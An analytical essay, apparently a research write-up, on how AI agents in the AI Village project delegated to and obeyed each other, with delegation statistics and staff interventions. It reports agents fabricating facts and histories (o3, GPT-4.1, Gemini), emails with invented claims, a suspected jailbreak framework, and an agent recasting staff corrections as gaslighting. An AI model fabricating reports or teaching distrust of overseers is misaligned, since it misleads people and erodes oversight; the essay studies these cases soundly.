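These totals also show that AI Digest counts some messages as more than one delegation, presumably when they give tasks to several agents. Otherwise, an agent could not make 111 requests in 70 messages.

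The followers' rates also changed. The table compares the chart on Fine-Tuned Leader's page with the one in AI Digest's *Kimi K2.6*, which covers a longer period in #best.

| Agent | Net per hour, leader's page | Net per hour, Kimi K2.6's page |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-Tuned Leader | +3.7 | +3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −0.8 | −0.4 |
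| Kimi K2.6 | −1.1 | −0.5 |

During the leader's time, all four followers received more requests than they made. This includes Claude Opus 4.8, which made more than it received over the longer period. The longer period includes the leader's week, so the true contrast is probably larger. Claude Opus 4.7's +0.8 most likely dates from the training project, since that model was no longer in the room.

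The most direct comparison is with Kimi K2.6, because Fine-Tuned Leader was a trained copy of the same model. As an ordinary agent, Kimi made 82 requests in 1,057 hours, or about one every 13 hours. The trained copy made about four an hour. The difference cannot all be attributed to training, because the copy also held a post, had followers who were expected to obey it, and worked on a joint project, while Kimi spent four months on an individual goal.

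#### Obedience

The followers agreed to all of the leader's requests and carried out all but one (99%). Agents did not comply this readily with every request, since others agreed to only 85% of Kimi's own requests and carried out 80%. Many of Kimi's requests were invitations to join its experiments with unusual prompts, and it told the others there was no pressure to accept.

The leader's requests were easier to obey because they were specific and concerned the one project that everyone in the room was working on. A follower that turned one down would have had no other work to do that counted. The 99% figure is therefore weak evidence of how agents would treat an official leader whose orders competed with their own goals.

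Fine-Tuned Leader directed others far more than it took direction from them. It carried out four of the 12 requests it received (33%), while o3 carried out 82% of 51. This is weak evidence about the leader's character, because the sample is small and it was offline for part of the week.

#### Orders in capitals

The agents had asked for a calm, consensus-building leader, but the permanent leader gave many of its orders in capitals. Nearly every round included some form of "NO pausing. NO searching. NO standing by." AI Village traces this tone to the examples the agents had used to train the leader.

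The orders also match what its followers were doing. Gemini 3.5 Flash often finished a task and then spent several turns searching the chat history for another one from the leader, and Claude Opus 4.8 kept pausing. AI Digest reports that Opus 4.8 continued to pause after the orders, and the Village's software had to send it automatic reminders to keep working. Agents therefore disobeyed at least one standing instruction, despite the 99% follow-through rate. AI Digest probably counts tasks given to particular agents, not general rules about behavior.

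AI Digest's profile also credits the leader with catching a bug that scrambled the order of data in the dashboard, but a follower, Kimi K2.6, caught it. In the message the profile quotes, the leader thanks Kimi for an "excellent catch" and then fixes the bug.

#### The vote that nobody called

The followers could have voted their leader out at any time. On Friday 5 June, Fine-Tuned Leader wrote in its memory that nobody had called a vote to replace it. It left the Village the following Monday.

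AI Village gives two explanations for why the followers didn't remove their leader. Orders never to pause kept them too busy to think about how well they were being led, and agents that lean towards consensus were unlikely to oppose a leader that presented itself as building one. The followers praised the leader until the end, Gemini 3.5 Flash most warmly. A further reason is that staff had told them to follow the leader, so removing it would have looked like abandoning the goal, even though the rules allowed it.

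The first explanation is open to some doubt, because the followers did get breaks from the leader's orders. A staff bug fix took the leader offline on Wednesday, and on Friday it ran out of credits, the prepaid budget for running the model, for about an hour. In that hour the team merged eight of the week's 60 code changes without it. The followers had shown they could work alone, but they took four more rounds of assignments from the leader when it came back.

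The followers may have seen no reason for a change. The dashboard was working, and none of them is known to have objected to the leader's manner. The fact that they didn't call a vote is weak evidence that they approved, and no stronger evidence that they felt unable to object.

### A different client each day

Four weeks later, the agents in #best gave orders to each other in a milder form. From 29 June to 3 July 2026 they competed to be the best AI assistant, and each day a different agent played a human client whom the others had to help. AI Digest names the five clients:

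- Gemini 3.5 Flash played Dr Evelyn Carter, a marine biologist applying for a grant.
- GPT-5.5 played Maya Chen, who ran a charity that rescued surplus food.
- Claude Opus 4.8 played Theo, an independent developer about to release a game.
- Claude Fable 5 played Nadia Ferreira, the owner of a letterpress studio in Providence that was preparing a festival programme.
- Claude Sonnet 5 played Priya Nakamura, a bookseller in Portland planning an anniversary week as her rent went up by 18%.

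The agents had also planned to take turns in June 2025, but this time the goal could not go ahead without someone in the role. The rotation lasted all five days.

A client could decide what it wanted and reject what it got, but unlike Fine-Tuned Leader, it also had to listen to its assistants' advice. Nadia wanted 5,000 copies of the programme on a total budget of $9,500. The assistants worked through the costs and persuaded her to settle for 1,200 and a free digital edition. Nobody is known to have bargained with Fine-Tuned Leader like this. The assistants were competing to give good service, which includes talking a client out of a mistake.

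The client was also the only source for many of the facts. Only Claude Sonnet 5 could say who worked in Priya's imaginary shop, so an assistant that needed to know had to ask. Gemini 3.5 Flash repeatedly made up the answer instead. It got the name of the shop's cat wrong, invented members of staff and published a page with the wrong raffle prize. Priya ordered it to take the page down and said it was the third time that day it had published something without asking her, and Gemini apologised. The day before, it had invented a street address and an email address for Nadia's festival, which it later admitted.

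These rebukes were sharper than those self-appointed coordinators usually gave, and a client had good grounds for them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had once talked other agents out of a correct accusation, but Gemini could not dispute the name of Priya's cat, because Sonnet 5 had decided it.

The role did not guarantee prompt work. Kimi K2.6, later described as Fine-Tuned Leader's most diligent follower, was often late during the contest. Once it went silent for hours on its assigned part of the work, then delivered figures with a broken link. Kimi may have been slower because clients did not issue timed rounds of orders, but the two weeks differed in too many ways to be sure.

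At the end of the week, the agents unanimously voted Claude Opus 4.8 best assistant, based on six criteria. GPT-5.5 was a close second. The agents cited Opus 4.8's consistency, the amount of its work that clients had approved and its lack of serious mistakes. They gave it the title for serving clients well, not for directing others, and the title came with no power over anyone.

The contest makes the delegation rates of newer models harder to interpret. Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 have slightly positive rates on Kimi's chart, but some of their requests may date from the day each spent as client, when its job was to give orders. One day has a limited effect, however, since Gemini 3.5 Flash also had a turn as client and its rate is −0.4.

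### One lead for the census

By November 2026 the agents had a formal leader for their census of AI agents, which involved a much larger group. Kimi K2.6's memory note of 20 November, reproduced by AI Digest, lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the lead, which supports GPT-5.1's account over GPT-5's list of co-leads. GPT-5.1 cites an entry in the project's issue tracker, so the leadership had probably changed without GPT-5 updating its notes. When each agent works from its own memory, agents can lose track of a formal leader as easily as an informal one.

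Fable 5.2 seems to have led mainly by ruling on what could go into the census. Kimi's record for 20 November refers to a "Ruling 234". If Fable 5.2 numbered its rulings from the start of the project, it had by then made nearly 30 each working day.

Some followers responded by doing nothing until they heard from the lead. GPT-5.1 wrote itself a rule that it would start work only when a message named it and gave it a concrete task within its remit, and several of its sessions that day were titled "Idle until explicit GPT-5.1 task". Kimi ended its day waiting for Fable 5.2 to assign it something on Monday.

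## How human viewers and staff responded

In the census, agents waited for instructions from another agent, but in the Village's first months they also took instructions from the public. Until mid-2025, anyone watching could write in the chat, and a viewer's message reached the agents just as another agent's did. Viewers therefore competed with would-be coordinators for the agents' time. Only staff had formal authority, and they occasionally used it against agents that got in the others' way.

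### Viewers as a source of direction

During the 2025 fundraiser, according to Tekofsky, viewers got Claude 3.7 Sonnet to make arcade games, Claude 3.5 Sonnet to watch cat videos and Gemini 2.5 Pro to teach maths in Spanish, and one viewer asked for an urgent four-day itinerary for Warsaw. After others prompted the agents to try to set up an OnlyFans page, staff began moderating the chat earlier than planned. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI agents raised $2,000 for EA charities*, partly blames unhelpful viewers for the modest total, but adds that the agents were easily diverted. That would also have made them hard to organise, since viewers' suggestions could draw them away from a plan.

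Outsiders influenced larger decisions too. The agents wanted to write an interactive story when staff let them choose their second goal. Staff hinted that this was a little underwhelming, and the agents combined it with a suggestion from Twitter to hold an event for 100 people. The event led to the weeks of searching for a venue.

Some viewers were better than the agents at spotting problems. According to AI Digest, viewers reminded the agents that they had no budget, and one offered to phone a library about a room before realising that the agents could book it online. After the agents produced a long series of broken links by typing them from memory, other viewers taught them to paste links instead. During the merchandise contest, Claude Opus 4 spent more than 75 minutes trying to create its store before a viewer, paleink, told it that the store's name was too long.

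#### The squirrel market

On the second day of the merchandise contest, viewers began posting invented market news. *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, an account by Gemini 2.5 Pro with corrections from staff, describes the user BearSquirrel reporting that squirrel-related stocks had fallen and Japanese bears were up. The users POTUS_live and SEC Squirrel then joined in. AI Digest adds that viewers claimed a 35% presidential subsidy for bears and a 9,872% rise in goldfish.

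Gemini immediately dropped its planned design, a neural network blooming like a flower, for a bear in the style of a Japanese woodblock print. It kept the bear when the supposed demand shifted to goldfish. Claude 3.7 Sonnet designed an "AI Village Squirrel Squad" shirt, but staff say only Gemini went on to sell merchandise based on the hoax. Both accounts could be right if Sonnet never put its shirt on sale.

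The hoax probably did little damage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in AI Digest's summary that Gemini never listed a product, but staff corrected this. Gemini's store was open 13 days before the end, and it uploaded the T-shirt with five days left. It made four sales and $22 in profit. It lost far more time to its own misclicks than to the change of design. Each agent was also competing alone, so although the hoaxers could mislead individual agents, there was no common plan for them to redirect.

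#### The productivity framework

In the last week of June 2025, a user called UnusualSquirrel tried to change how the whole team worked by promoting "7D OS", a framework that sorted agents' work into seven dimensions: mind, body, memory, voice, spirit, void and center. AI Digest reports that three other viewers warned the agents that it was an attempt to jailbreak them, or talk them out of their normal restraints.

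o3 made the framework look established. It said that the team had been tracking "Mind/Body/Voice metrics since March" and had improved its speed by 18%. The Village opened in April, and o3 joined two weeks later, so this was impossible. When pressed, o3 admitted that the document existed only in its private drafts, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet confirmed that they had never seen it. If they had believed o3, a stranger's idea would have become a team practice with a history.

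It is unclear whether the framework was really an attack. AI Digest records no proof from the viewers who raised the alarm, and a sincere enthusiast might have behaved the same way. Either way, the framework would have distracted the agents from their own plans.

### Whether any agent acted as a gatekeeper

All the agents read the same chat, so none of them could decide which viewers the others heard. GPT-4.1's memory note of 21 May 2025, reproduced by AI Digest, lists a duty that sounds like that kind of control, "override handler on user instruction". The phrase may mean that GPT-4.1 would pass viewers' orders on to the team, or only that it would suspend its own protocols if a viewer told it to. There is no sign that the other agents ever checked a viewer's request with it.

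Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the main contact for people outside the chat. Shortly before the story event, it tweeted a request for someone to run the evening. Larissa Schiavo, who worked with the AI welfare organisation Eleos, volunteered, and Sonnet emailed her back 15 minutes later. But Claude Opus 4 was also recruiting, and two people from the sign-up list had accepted. During the event, Schiavo wrote in the chat herself, so she did not need to go through Sonnet.

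In the case of 7D OS, other viewers did the screening. They could not always make the agents listen, as the search for the contact list had shown earlier that month. The agents also asked people for help, for example with solving CAPTCHAs, so a strict gatekeeper would have blocked some of the help they needed.

Staff said they closed the chat for a different reason, which was to see what strategies the agents would adopt without human advice and how well they would carry them out. Outsiders could still reach the agents by email and through comments on their blogs. In November 2025, according to Davis in *The Best Lack All Conviction*, a reader called Anomie told Claude Opus 4.5 that it was vital to remember two lines by Yeats. Opus 4.5 put them in its memory under a heading marked "CRITICAL".

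Davis's comment about gullibility also pointed out that a stranger had no authority to declare anything important, and suggested that Opus 4.5 write about the problem. Opus 4.5 did so, even though the comment had warned it about following strangers' suggestions. Claude Opus 4.1, which had confused itself with Opus 4.5, also wrote a post in response.

Outsiders could also organise other people. In February 2026, the agents were trying to get a park cleaned. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* describes a volunteer, bearsharktopus-dev, who became an important ally and set up her own group. She was better placed than any agent to take charge of work that had to be done in a park, and she carried out the project's first documented clean-up, in Philadelphia, without waiting for the event the agents had scheduled.

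### What staff did about agents that caused trouble

Staff could change the task, tell an agent to stop, or remove the agent. They often changed the task first, and removed only one agent specifically for derailing the others.

GPT-4o had kept pausing itself for no clear reason. Its successor, GPT-4.1, stayed awake, but Tekofsky says it wrote false reports on what other agents were doing, took on tasks and then abandoned them, and produced documents that nobody used. Staff eventually prompted it to go back to sleep. GPT-4.1 was not a coordinator, since it rarely asked other agents to do anything, but its reports could still have misled any agent that used them to plan the group's work.

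Staff had the same worry about o4-mini, which replaced it in May. When o4-mini described a story draft it had never opened, the Village's director, Adam, told it that making things up would confuse viewers and the other agents. AI Digest quotes him adding that a newcomer did not need to know all the answers.

#### o3's retirement

Staff first ended the venue search that o3 was handling badly, but did not put another agent in charge of the event. They suspected that a Claude model would have led the search much better. The evidence is mixed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 sent seven emails to venues between them, compared with o3's one, but Sonnet negotiated with one venue before learning that it cost $7,500.

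o3 stayed for another five months before staff retired it. By Tekofsky's account, the problem was the false information it spread, not the fact that it directed others. Retirement need not be final, because an agent can return later with its memory intact.

Staff treated DeepSeek-V3.2 more leniently. In *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*, they name it as a notable case of an agent drifting from its goal, because it tried to recruit others to its own schemes. It was still in the Village for the November 2026 census, so trying to recruit others was apparently not enough to get an agent removed.

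#### The bug reports

Gemini 2.5 Pro persuaded other agents that the Village's software was full of bugs. Kozobarich and Horwitz, in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, describe the model as a self-appointed "Bug Czar" that once led a week of debugging in which the agents documented 26 bugs. Most of the supposed bugs were the agents' own mistakes, such as clicking in the wrong place.

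Staff tried to stop the bug reports without removing Gemini. During the debates of September 2025, they repeatedly told the agents to focus on debating. The agents found that they could not reproduce 48% of the bugs. AI Digest records that in October staff asked all the agents not to track or report supposed bugs and to choose something else from "the endless possibilities". They had to explain the problem again in December. The other agents may have kept returning to Gemini's account of a hostile system because they could use it to excuse every failure.

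In the poverty project, Gemini had ordered the group to email charities. Tekofsky reports that during this campaign and the later promotion of a game, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails. Most went to addresses that did not exist, and the majority contained invented claims about partnerships or users. After these and other incidents, staff told the agents not to send people unsolicited messages, which ruled out plans like Gemini's. Gemini had chosen the strategy, but the Claude agents had written the emails, so a rule for everyone made more sense than a penalty for the organiser.

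#### Gemini 3.1 Pro's errands

AI Digest reports that posting on GitHub for other agents often distracted Gemini 3.1 Pro from its own goal of gaining Twitter followers, until staff put a stop to the GitHub posts. On 3 November 2026, staff also told it to stop posting on Twitter and contacting people, after noticing that its messages were repetitive. Gemini recorded this instruction in its memory note as a "critical admin override".

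The GitHub order made Gemini less useful to its colleagues but took little power from it, because it was posting what others asked it to. Gemini could have become a gatekeeper by choosing whose messages to publish, but it is not known to have done so.

#### Who was left to lead

Of GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, only o3 directed others more often than they directed it, so its retirement is the only one of these interventions that removed a leading coordinator. A chart in AI Digest's profile of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which left in February 2026, shows no clear successor to o3. Apart from o3 and the short-lived o4-mini, the highest net delegation rates are +0.1, for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. But o3's rate had fallen months before it left, so removing it probably changed less than its overall rate of +0.3 suggests.

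Staff had more influence over who led when they chose models and goals. They had added o3 without knowing that it would start giving orders. According to AI Digest, staff gave 22 agents a goal each on 6 July 2026, and Claude Opus 4.8's was to help all the others. That goal gave Opus 4.8 a reason to organise the other agents without first having to win them over, an advantage no self-appointed coordinator had.

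### The invented document

The agents usually accept corrections from people, but Kozobarich describes a case in which they refused. They spent a day searching for a document they had imagined. When people told them it did not exist, the agents took this for gaslighting.

The agents' logs showed that they had searched for the document and discussed whether it was real. Kozobarich points out that this proved only that they had searched. But an agent that starts each session from written notes has little other evidence, and several agents had notes about the same search. To believe the correction, they had to accept that all these records were based on a mistake.

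The Claude Code copy of Opus 4.5 later wrote an entry on the incident for a document on the Village's history. It describes the incident as a formative moment when the agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements". AI Digest says that agent arrived on day 300, in late January 2026. Kozobarich does not date the search, so the agent may have arrived after it. In that case, the agent turned other agents' records of a false belief into a story about standing up to authority. The entry omits that staff had been right, so any newcomer that read it would learn to distrust them.

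During the search for the contact list in June 2025, staff explained how one agent's false claim could have got into everyone's notes. If staff say only that a document does not exist, the agents still have to account for their notes, and they may conclude that staff are being dishonest. This may be why the outcomes differed, but Kozobarich does not give the wording of the correction in the later case.

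*When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An et al., 2026) studies the Mandela effect in groups of agents. Other agents supplied the false evidence in the experiment Kozobarich describes, but the Village agents produced their own evidence by searching, and more searching would have produced more of it.

Individual agents also rewrote corrections. After staff explained in December 2025 that most bugs were user error, Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded the event as "The Great Misinterpretation" and accepted that the bugs it had named came from its own mistakes. Gemini 3 Pro sensibly asked a human volunteer to try to reproduce the bugs, and the volunteer could not. But Kozobarich and Horwitz report that Gemini 3 Pro then credited itself in its memory with disproving the bugs and left out the staff's earlier explanation.

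Viewers have also tried to correct the agents' shared history. In August 2026, floomf2653 published time-stamped evidence against the agents' draft post about the supposed impersonation of Claude Opus 4.5. The agents had already filed the incident as the 66th instance of a pattern, so anyone correcting it also had to contend with the similar cases they had recorded.

### How outside observers described the organisers

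Many outside descriptions of the agents mix what an agent did with a guess about its character. In *PRIMARY HOPE*, Schiavo calls o3 "a bit of a bossy boots" and says she would be delighted to have a teammate like Claude 3.7 Sonnet. She saw o3 insist that it could phone her, that it could read the story in the park itself and that its name was Olivia Zhao. These are false claims about its abilities and identity, not orders. o3's high delegation rate that spring supports her impression better than these examples do.

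She also credits Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the most help when the story broke down in front of the audience, but AI Digest says Claude Opus 4 made the live correction. Both may have helped, or she could easily have confused the two Claude models in a busy chat while running the event.

Davis gives stronger evidence of o3's influence in its last weeks. In late November 2025, the agents' goal was to write blogs, but Davis found them spending most of their time on a code repository that o3 had kept from the poverty project. o3 had published nothing on its blog since 17 November. When Davis asked about this on the Village's Discord server, a spectator said that o3 had "managed to somehow lure other agents into helping it". Davis observed the repository work and the missing posts himself, but the claim of luring is second-hand, and the agents may have joined in because they saw a fault and wanted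 to fix it.

Kozobarich and Horwitz watched for much longer, though they call their article far from rigorous. They report that Gemini 2.5 Pro appointed itself coordinator of the poverty project, told a colleague "Your goal is countermanded" and ordered another to take responsibility for a document. These messages show that it tried to take charge, but not that anyone obeyed, and its net delegation rate for 2025 rounds to zero. The group did follow its order to start emailing charities, so "coordinator" is accurate for that part of the project.

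Their description of Gemini as a "martyred middle manager" goes beyond what the chat messages support. It rests partly on the displayed reasoning, where Gemini called competitors "smug bastards" while congratulating them in the chat. But Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect that a separate model summarised the reasoning and added its own tone. If so, the resentment may have come from the summariser. The chat messages are more reliable evidence of how Gemini treated its colleagues.

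Kokotajlo was mostly interested in what the organisers might become. In *My pitch for the AI Village*, he makes a wild guess that AI safety funders should spend $4 million a year on the project, and admits he is biased because it was largely his idea. He suggests the project might show that OpenAI's o-series models are more power-hungry and manipulative over long periods than Claude models. o3's many requests are weak evidence that it wants power, and its false claims mostly look like mistakes rather than manipulation.

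Some forum readers doubted that such discoveries would justify the money. A commenter on *Season Recap of the Village* argued that existing work already demonstrated the same capabilities. Another worried that the project would mainly add to the hype around AI. Kokotajlo found the agents adorable and expected that many other people would too, which would make them less cautious about AI. The agents' charm can also distort accounts of who led, because an agent with a funny title is easier to remember than one that quietly kept the others supplied with work.

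*My pitch for the AI Village* also includes a story, labeled as fiction, about the Village's future. In it, internet trolls turn most of the agents into a "Cult of the Paperclip" in late 2025, moderators decide to wait, and the agents recover on their own. A commenter objected that the story relied on too many unwarranted assumptions. By late 2025, staff had closed the chat that viewers might have used to try to manipulate the agents this way.

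## How the roles changed across goals and seasons

Calling o3 bossy implies that it directed others because of the model's character, but the cause could also have been a habit built up in its memory, the goal, or the other agents around it. If the cause is the model's character, an agent should direct others at about the same rate whatever it is working on. If the cause is memory, the rate should change slowly and carry over from one goal to the next, as the agent's notes do. If it is the goal, many agents' rates should shift together when staff set a new one. If it is the other agents, an agent's rate should change when another agent joins or leaves its room.

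### How much each kind of goal left to coordinate

Goals with one shared product gave the agents the most to coordinate, because each agent's work had to fit the others'. In 2025 self-appointed coordinators did much of this work. For example, o3 set the data format for the poverty project. In June 2026 the agents in #best planned another live event, the Human×AI Field Day. According to AI Digest's *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, that model took on the printed materials and interactive stations. AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Fable 5 played a shy guest named Sam, walked through every handout and sign, and found a station that led nowhere. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had the highest net delegation rates in #best from 9 June, at +0.5 and +0.3, though these figures also cover the assistant contest. A human did some of the organising too. AI Digest records that someone called Larissa asked the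 agents to remove duplication from their repository, and they immediately cut it down to one set of operating instructions.

The November 2026 census was a much larger shared product, and it had a formal lead, Claude Fable 5.2. The agents under it responded to this arrangement differently. AI Digest's *Claude Haiku 4.5* reproduces a note in which Haiku 4.5 recorded "zero violations" of a standing order from Fable 5.2. It then ended 24 November with five sessions in ten minutes, all titled "silent standby". Claude Opus 5's note, also reproduced by AI Digest, is an instruction to act by default, which meant finding unclaimed work, claiming it, and offering to drop it if it belonged to someone else. Fable 5.2 could also stop another agent's work, and it paused Gemini 3.5 Flash's notes after eleven of that agent's summaries cited nonexistent posts.

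Agents had very little to coordinate when they competed openly. Claude Opus 4 won the 2025 merchandise contest with a profit of $126. AI Digest says it published more than 25 promotional articles, and it made only four requests of other agents during its whole time in the Village. o3 was for a while the only agent without a store, so it helped its rivals. In an early 2026 interview, *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, Tekofsky says this help was so bad that it would have worked well as sabotage, though she thinks o3 probably meant to help. o3 also published an exposé of a "mystery discount" that Opus 4 had advertised but that didn't exist.

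In the games contest that August, agents announced which games they were beating, and others switched to those games. These announcements had more effect than most status reports, but nobody arranged who would play what, and each agent was still playing for itself.

In the debates of September 2025, the agents worked in teams. There were seven of them, enough for two teams of three and a judge. The roles of leader, deputy leader and whip came from the debating format, and Opus 4 held all three at different times. A team's leader seems to have had a speaking slot but no power over its teammates. The agents mostly needed to coordinate timing. Opus 4 once forfeited its whip speech by missing a 30-second deadline by 14 seconds, and afterwards backed a change to 60 seconds. According to its memory note, staff also told the agents to keep the debates running without waiting for instructions, so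 the agents had apparently been waiting for someone to start them even with roles assigned.

Tekofsky says o3 won the debates, one of only two goals in 2025 at which a non-Claude model clearly came first. She says in the interview that o3 also reliably won when people had models play Diplomacy, a board game about negotiating alliances. By the time of the debates, its net delegation rate was only about +0.1, so being persuasive did not make it hand out work.

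Mutual coaching was the only goal in which the task was to influence other agents. From 29 September to 3 October 2025, the agents had to help each other overcome recurring problems. They wrote a "Mutual-Aid Playbook" and coached each other to stop repeating failed actions. AI Digest considers the best result to be more than 175 minutes of productive silence from Gemini 2.5 Pro. No agent stands out as the coordinator of that week. The net delegation rate would not reliably identify one, because an agent that gives ten nudges and receives ten scores zero, the same as an agent that gives and receives none.

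### Separate goals from July 2026

On 6 July 2026 staff gave each agent its own goal, and these goals ran until early November. In AI Digest's chart for this period, 29 of the 38 agents have net rates within 0.1 of zero. The chart leaves out Fable 5.2, so it probably stops before the census.

Most of the exceptions had work that depended on other agents:

- **Claude Opus 4.8 (+0.3)** had to help every other agent reach its goal. AI Digest reports that this narrowed to publishing fiction and poems by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has the lowest rate on the chart, −0.5. Opus 4.8 was probably managing one agent more than it was coordinating the Village.
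- **Gemini 3.8 Flash (−0.3)** also had a helper's goal, "Maximize jobs done for AI Village agents", according to AI Digest's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*. It succeeded when others gave it work, so its rate has the opposite sign.
- **Claude Opus 5 (+0.3)** was disproving conjectures in graph theory, and several agents reran its disproofs. Many of its 214 requests may have been for checks of this kind.
- **GLM-5.2 (+0.2)** could not post to Substack or GitHub. AI Digest's *GLM-5.2* describes it drafting text for other agents to post.

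Claude Fable 5 relayed questions and nudges from Nervli, a human who could read the chat but not write in it, so some of the requests counted as Fable 5's came from Nervli.

Wider attempts to organise other agents got little response. Fable 5 turned down nearly all of its colleagues' frameworks, templates and tracking schemes. When DeepSeek-V3.2 proposed accessibility testing, GLM-5.2 replied that it was concentrating on throughput. Kimi K2.6 invited nearly every model to join its experiments, and most politely declined. Opus 5 agreed to only 64% of the 36 requests it received, far below the usual rate. Unlike followers of a shared goal, an agent with its own number to maximise had a good reason to refuse work on someone else's plan.

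### From o3 to the Claude models

In 2025 o3 and o4-mini had the highest net rates, and no Claude model on o3's page was above zero. In AI Digest's 2026 charts for #best, Claude Opus 4.7 is at +0.4, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 are at +0.2, and three other Claude models are at +0.1. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 is at +0.1 and GPT-5.5 is at 0.0, while Gemini 3.5 Flash is at −0.4 and Kimi K2.6 is at −0.5. Leaving aside the trained leader, the directing seems to have passed from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's.

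The OpenAI half of this comparison is weak because OpenAI's lead came from o3, and most of it dates from the spring. o4-mini made one request in its brief stay, GPT-4.1 was the strongest net receiver, and the other OpenAI models of 2025 were at zero or just below.

The half of the claim about Anthropic is stronger, but it holds only in #best. In #rest, AI Digest puts DeepSeek-V3.2 far ahead at +1.0, while Claude models range from +0.3 for Opus 4.5 to −0.7 for Haiku 4.5. If Anthropic's models had generally become more inclined to direct others, the ones in #rest should show it too, unless only the newest models changed.

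A single goal, training the leader, also raised Opus 4.7's figure, since its rate during that project was about +0.8. It is possible to estimate how much the project contributed:

- Opus 4.7 spent about six weeks in #best, or roughly 120 hours. At +0.4 an hour, it made about 48 more requests than it received.
- One 20-hour week at +0.8 accounts for 16 of these.
- The other 32 came from the remaining 100 hours, which gives a rate of about +0.3.

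If the chart counts only hours in #best, Opus 4.7 also directed others on goals besides the leader project, so that project explains only part of its lead. It stopped directing others after it left #best, and its rate was 0.0 in #rest and again under separate goals. Its net rate over its whole stay was only +0.02, according to AI Digest's totals.

The table follows ten agents from the two rooms into the period of separate goals. The room charts include no agents who joined after early July, so the charts probably end around then.

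| Agent | Room | Net rate in that room | Net rate under separate goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | #rest | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | #best | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | #rest | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | #best | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | #best | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | #best | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | #best | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | #best | −0.5 | +0.1 |
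| Gemini 3.1 Pro | #rest | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | #rest | −0.7 | +0.1 |

Eight of the ten models moved closer to zero, and three changed sign. Only Claude Opus 4.8 moved away from zero, and staff had given it a reason to involve itself in everyone's work. Over its whole stay it made 422 requests in 1,067 hours, or 0.40 an hour. o3, which had not been asked to direct others, made 0.37 an hour.

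### Goal, company, model and memory

The size of the group changed along with the goal in July 2026, when agents that had shared a room with a handful of others, or with about fifteen, moved into one chat with dozens. A better test of the goal comes from #rest the week before, when its agents already had individual goals. GLM-5.2 joined on the Friday of that week, and the #rest chart on its AI Digest page seems to cover only that week's goal. DeepSeek's rate there is +0.5, half its usual figure in #rest, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's is 0.0 instead of −0.6. Twelve of the fourteen agents are within 0.1 of zero. The room and most of its members had stayed the same, so the goal probably caused most of the fall, though one week gives few requests to count.

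Company affects the net rate for a simple arithmetical reason. Every request that one agent gives, another receives. If agent *i* is active for *h*ᵢ hours at a net rate of *r*ᵢ, the requests in a room must balance:

Σ *h*ᵢ*r*ᵢ = 0

Fine-Tuned Leader's rate of +3.7 per hour over 27 hours is a surplus of about 100 requests, so the other agents must have had a combined deficit of the same size. Opus 4.8's rate was −0.7 in the period that included the leader's week and +0.5 from 9 June, the day after the leader left. GPT-5.5's rose from −0.6 to +0.3. Neither agent's character had to change for its rate to turn positive, because at least one agent must be above zero unless every agent's requests balance exactly.

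The arithmetic does not determine which agents rise when a leader leaves. Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash remained net receivers after 9 June, at −0.5 and −0.3, although they shared a room and goals with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. This is some evidence of a stable difference between the agents, which could come from their models or their notes. Kimi's score later turned positive, once it had its own experiments to recruit for.

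An agent's role could also depend on which other agents it worked with. Tekofsky says in *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests* that many of the earlier models went along with whoever came up with the first solution, although some push back more than others. During the January 2026 election, some agents reasoned that they should vote for DeepSeek because it already had the most votes. In a group that defers like this, an agent could end up in charge because it answered quickly, while a slower agent with the same inclinations would follow.

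Claude Fable 5.1 looked for this kind of influence in a study of 17 months of Village logs, which it wrote for its own goal. AI Digest reports that it first found agents imitating their peers, then withdrew the finding because the effect disappeared when it used fixed effects to control for stable differences. That does not rule out imitation, but it shows how easily agents that are already alike can seem to copy each other. The study also found that 1,574 automated nudges in the chat had no lasting effect, while one edit to the standing prompt raised agents' use of comments in their commands from 0% to 78% in three days. A change in who directs whom between 2025 and 2026 could therefore partly come from staff's wording.

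The best evidence that a behaviour comes from the model itself concerns o3's habit of making things up, not its habit of giving orders. Staff can run side villages, where models start with empty memories. In one of these, Tekofsky asked all the models to start a Twitter account. The Claude models refused or ran into obstacles, GPT-5 kept trying, and o3 reported a made-up handle and password. So o3 did not need months in the Village to start making things up. No one has published a test of whether a fresh o3 also starts giving orders. The o3 in the Village gave far fewer orders from August 2025 than it had in the spring, although the model had not changed.

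When the Opus models had separate goals, their rates of directing others ranged from −0.2 for Opus 4.5 to +0.3 for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, with Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 5.5 all at 0.0. This spread fits their different tasks better than a shared temperament. Tekofsky also says that successive Claude models have much the same personality, which would suggest similar rates, but she was speaking before most of these models existed.

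Memory can entrench a habit. Tekofsky gives the example of an agent whose notes list 37 interface errors, so it mistakes its next misclick for a 38th. A correction from staff then adds only one line against those 38. Notes about whom an agent usually asks for things, or waits for, could build up in the same way. But the notes carried over in June and July 2026, and the rates at which agents directed others still changed within weeks. Memory may affect how an agent directs others, but it does not seem to keep the rate steady when the goal changes.

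### One copy, one memory

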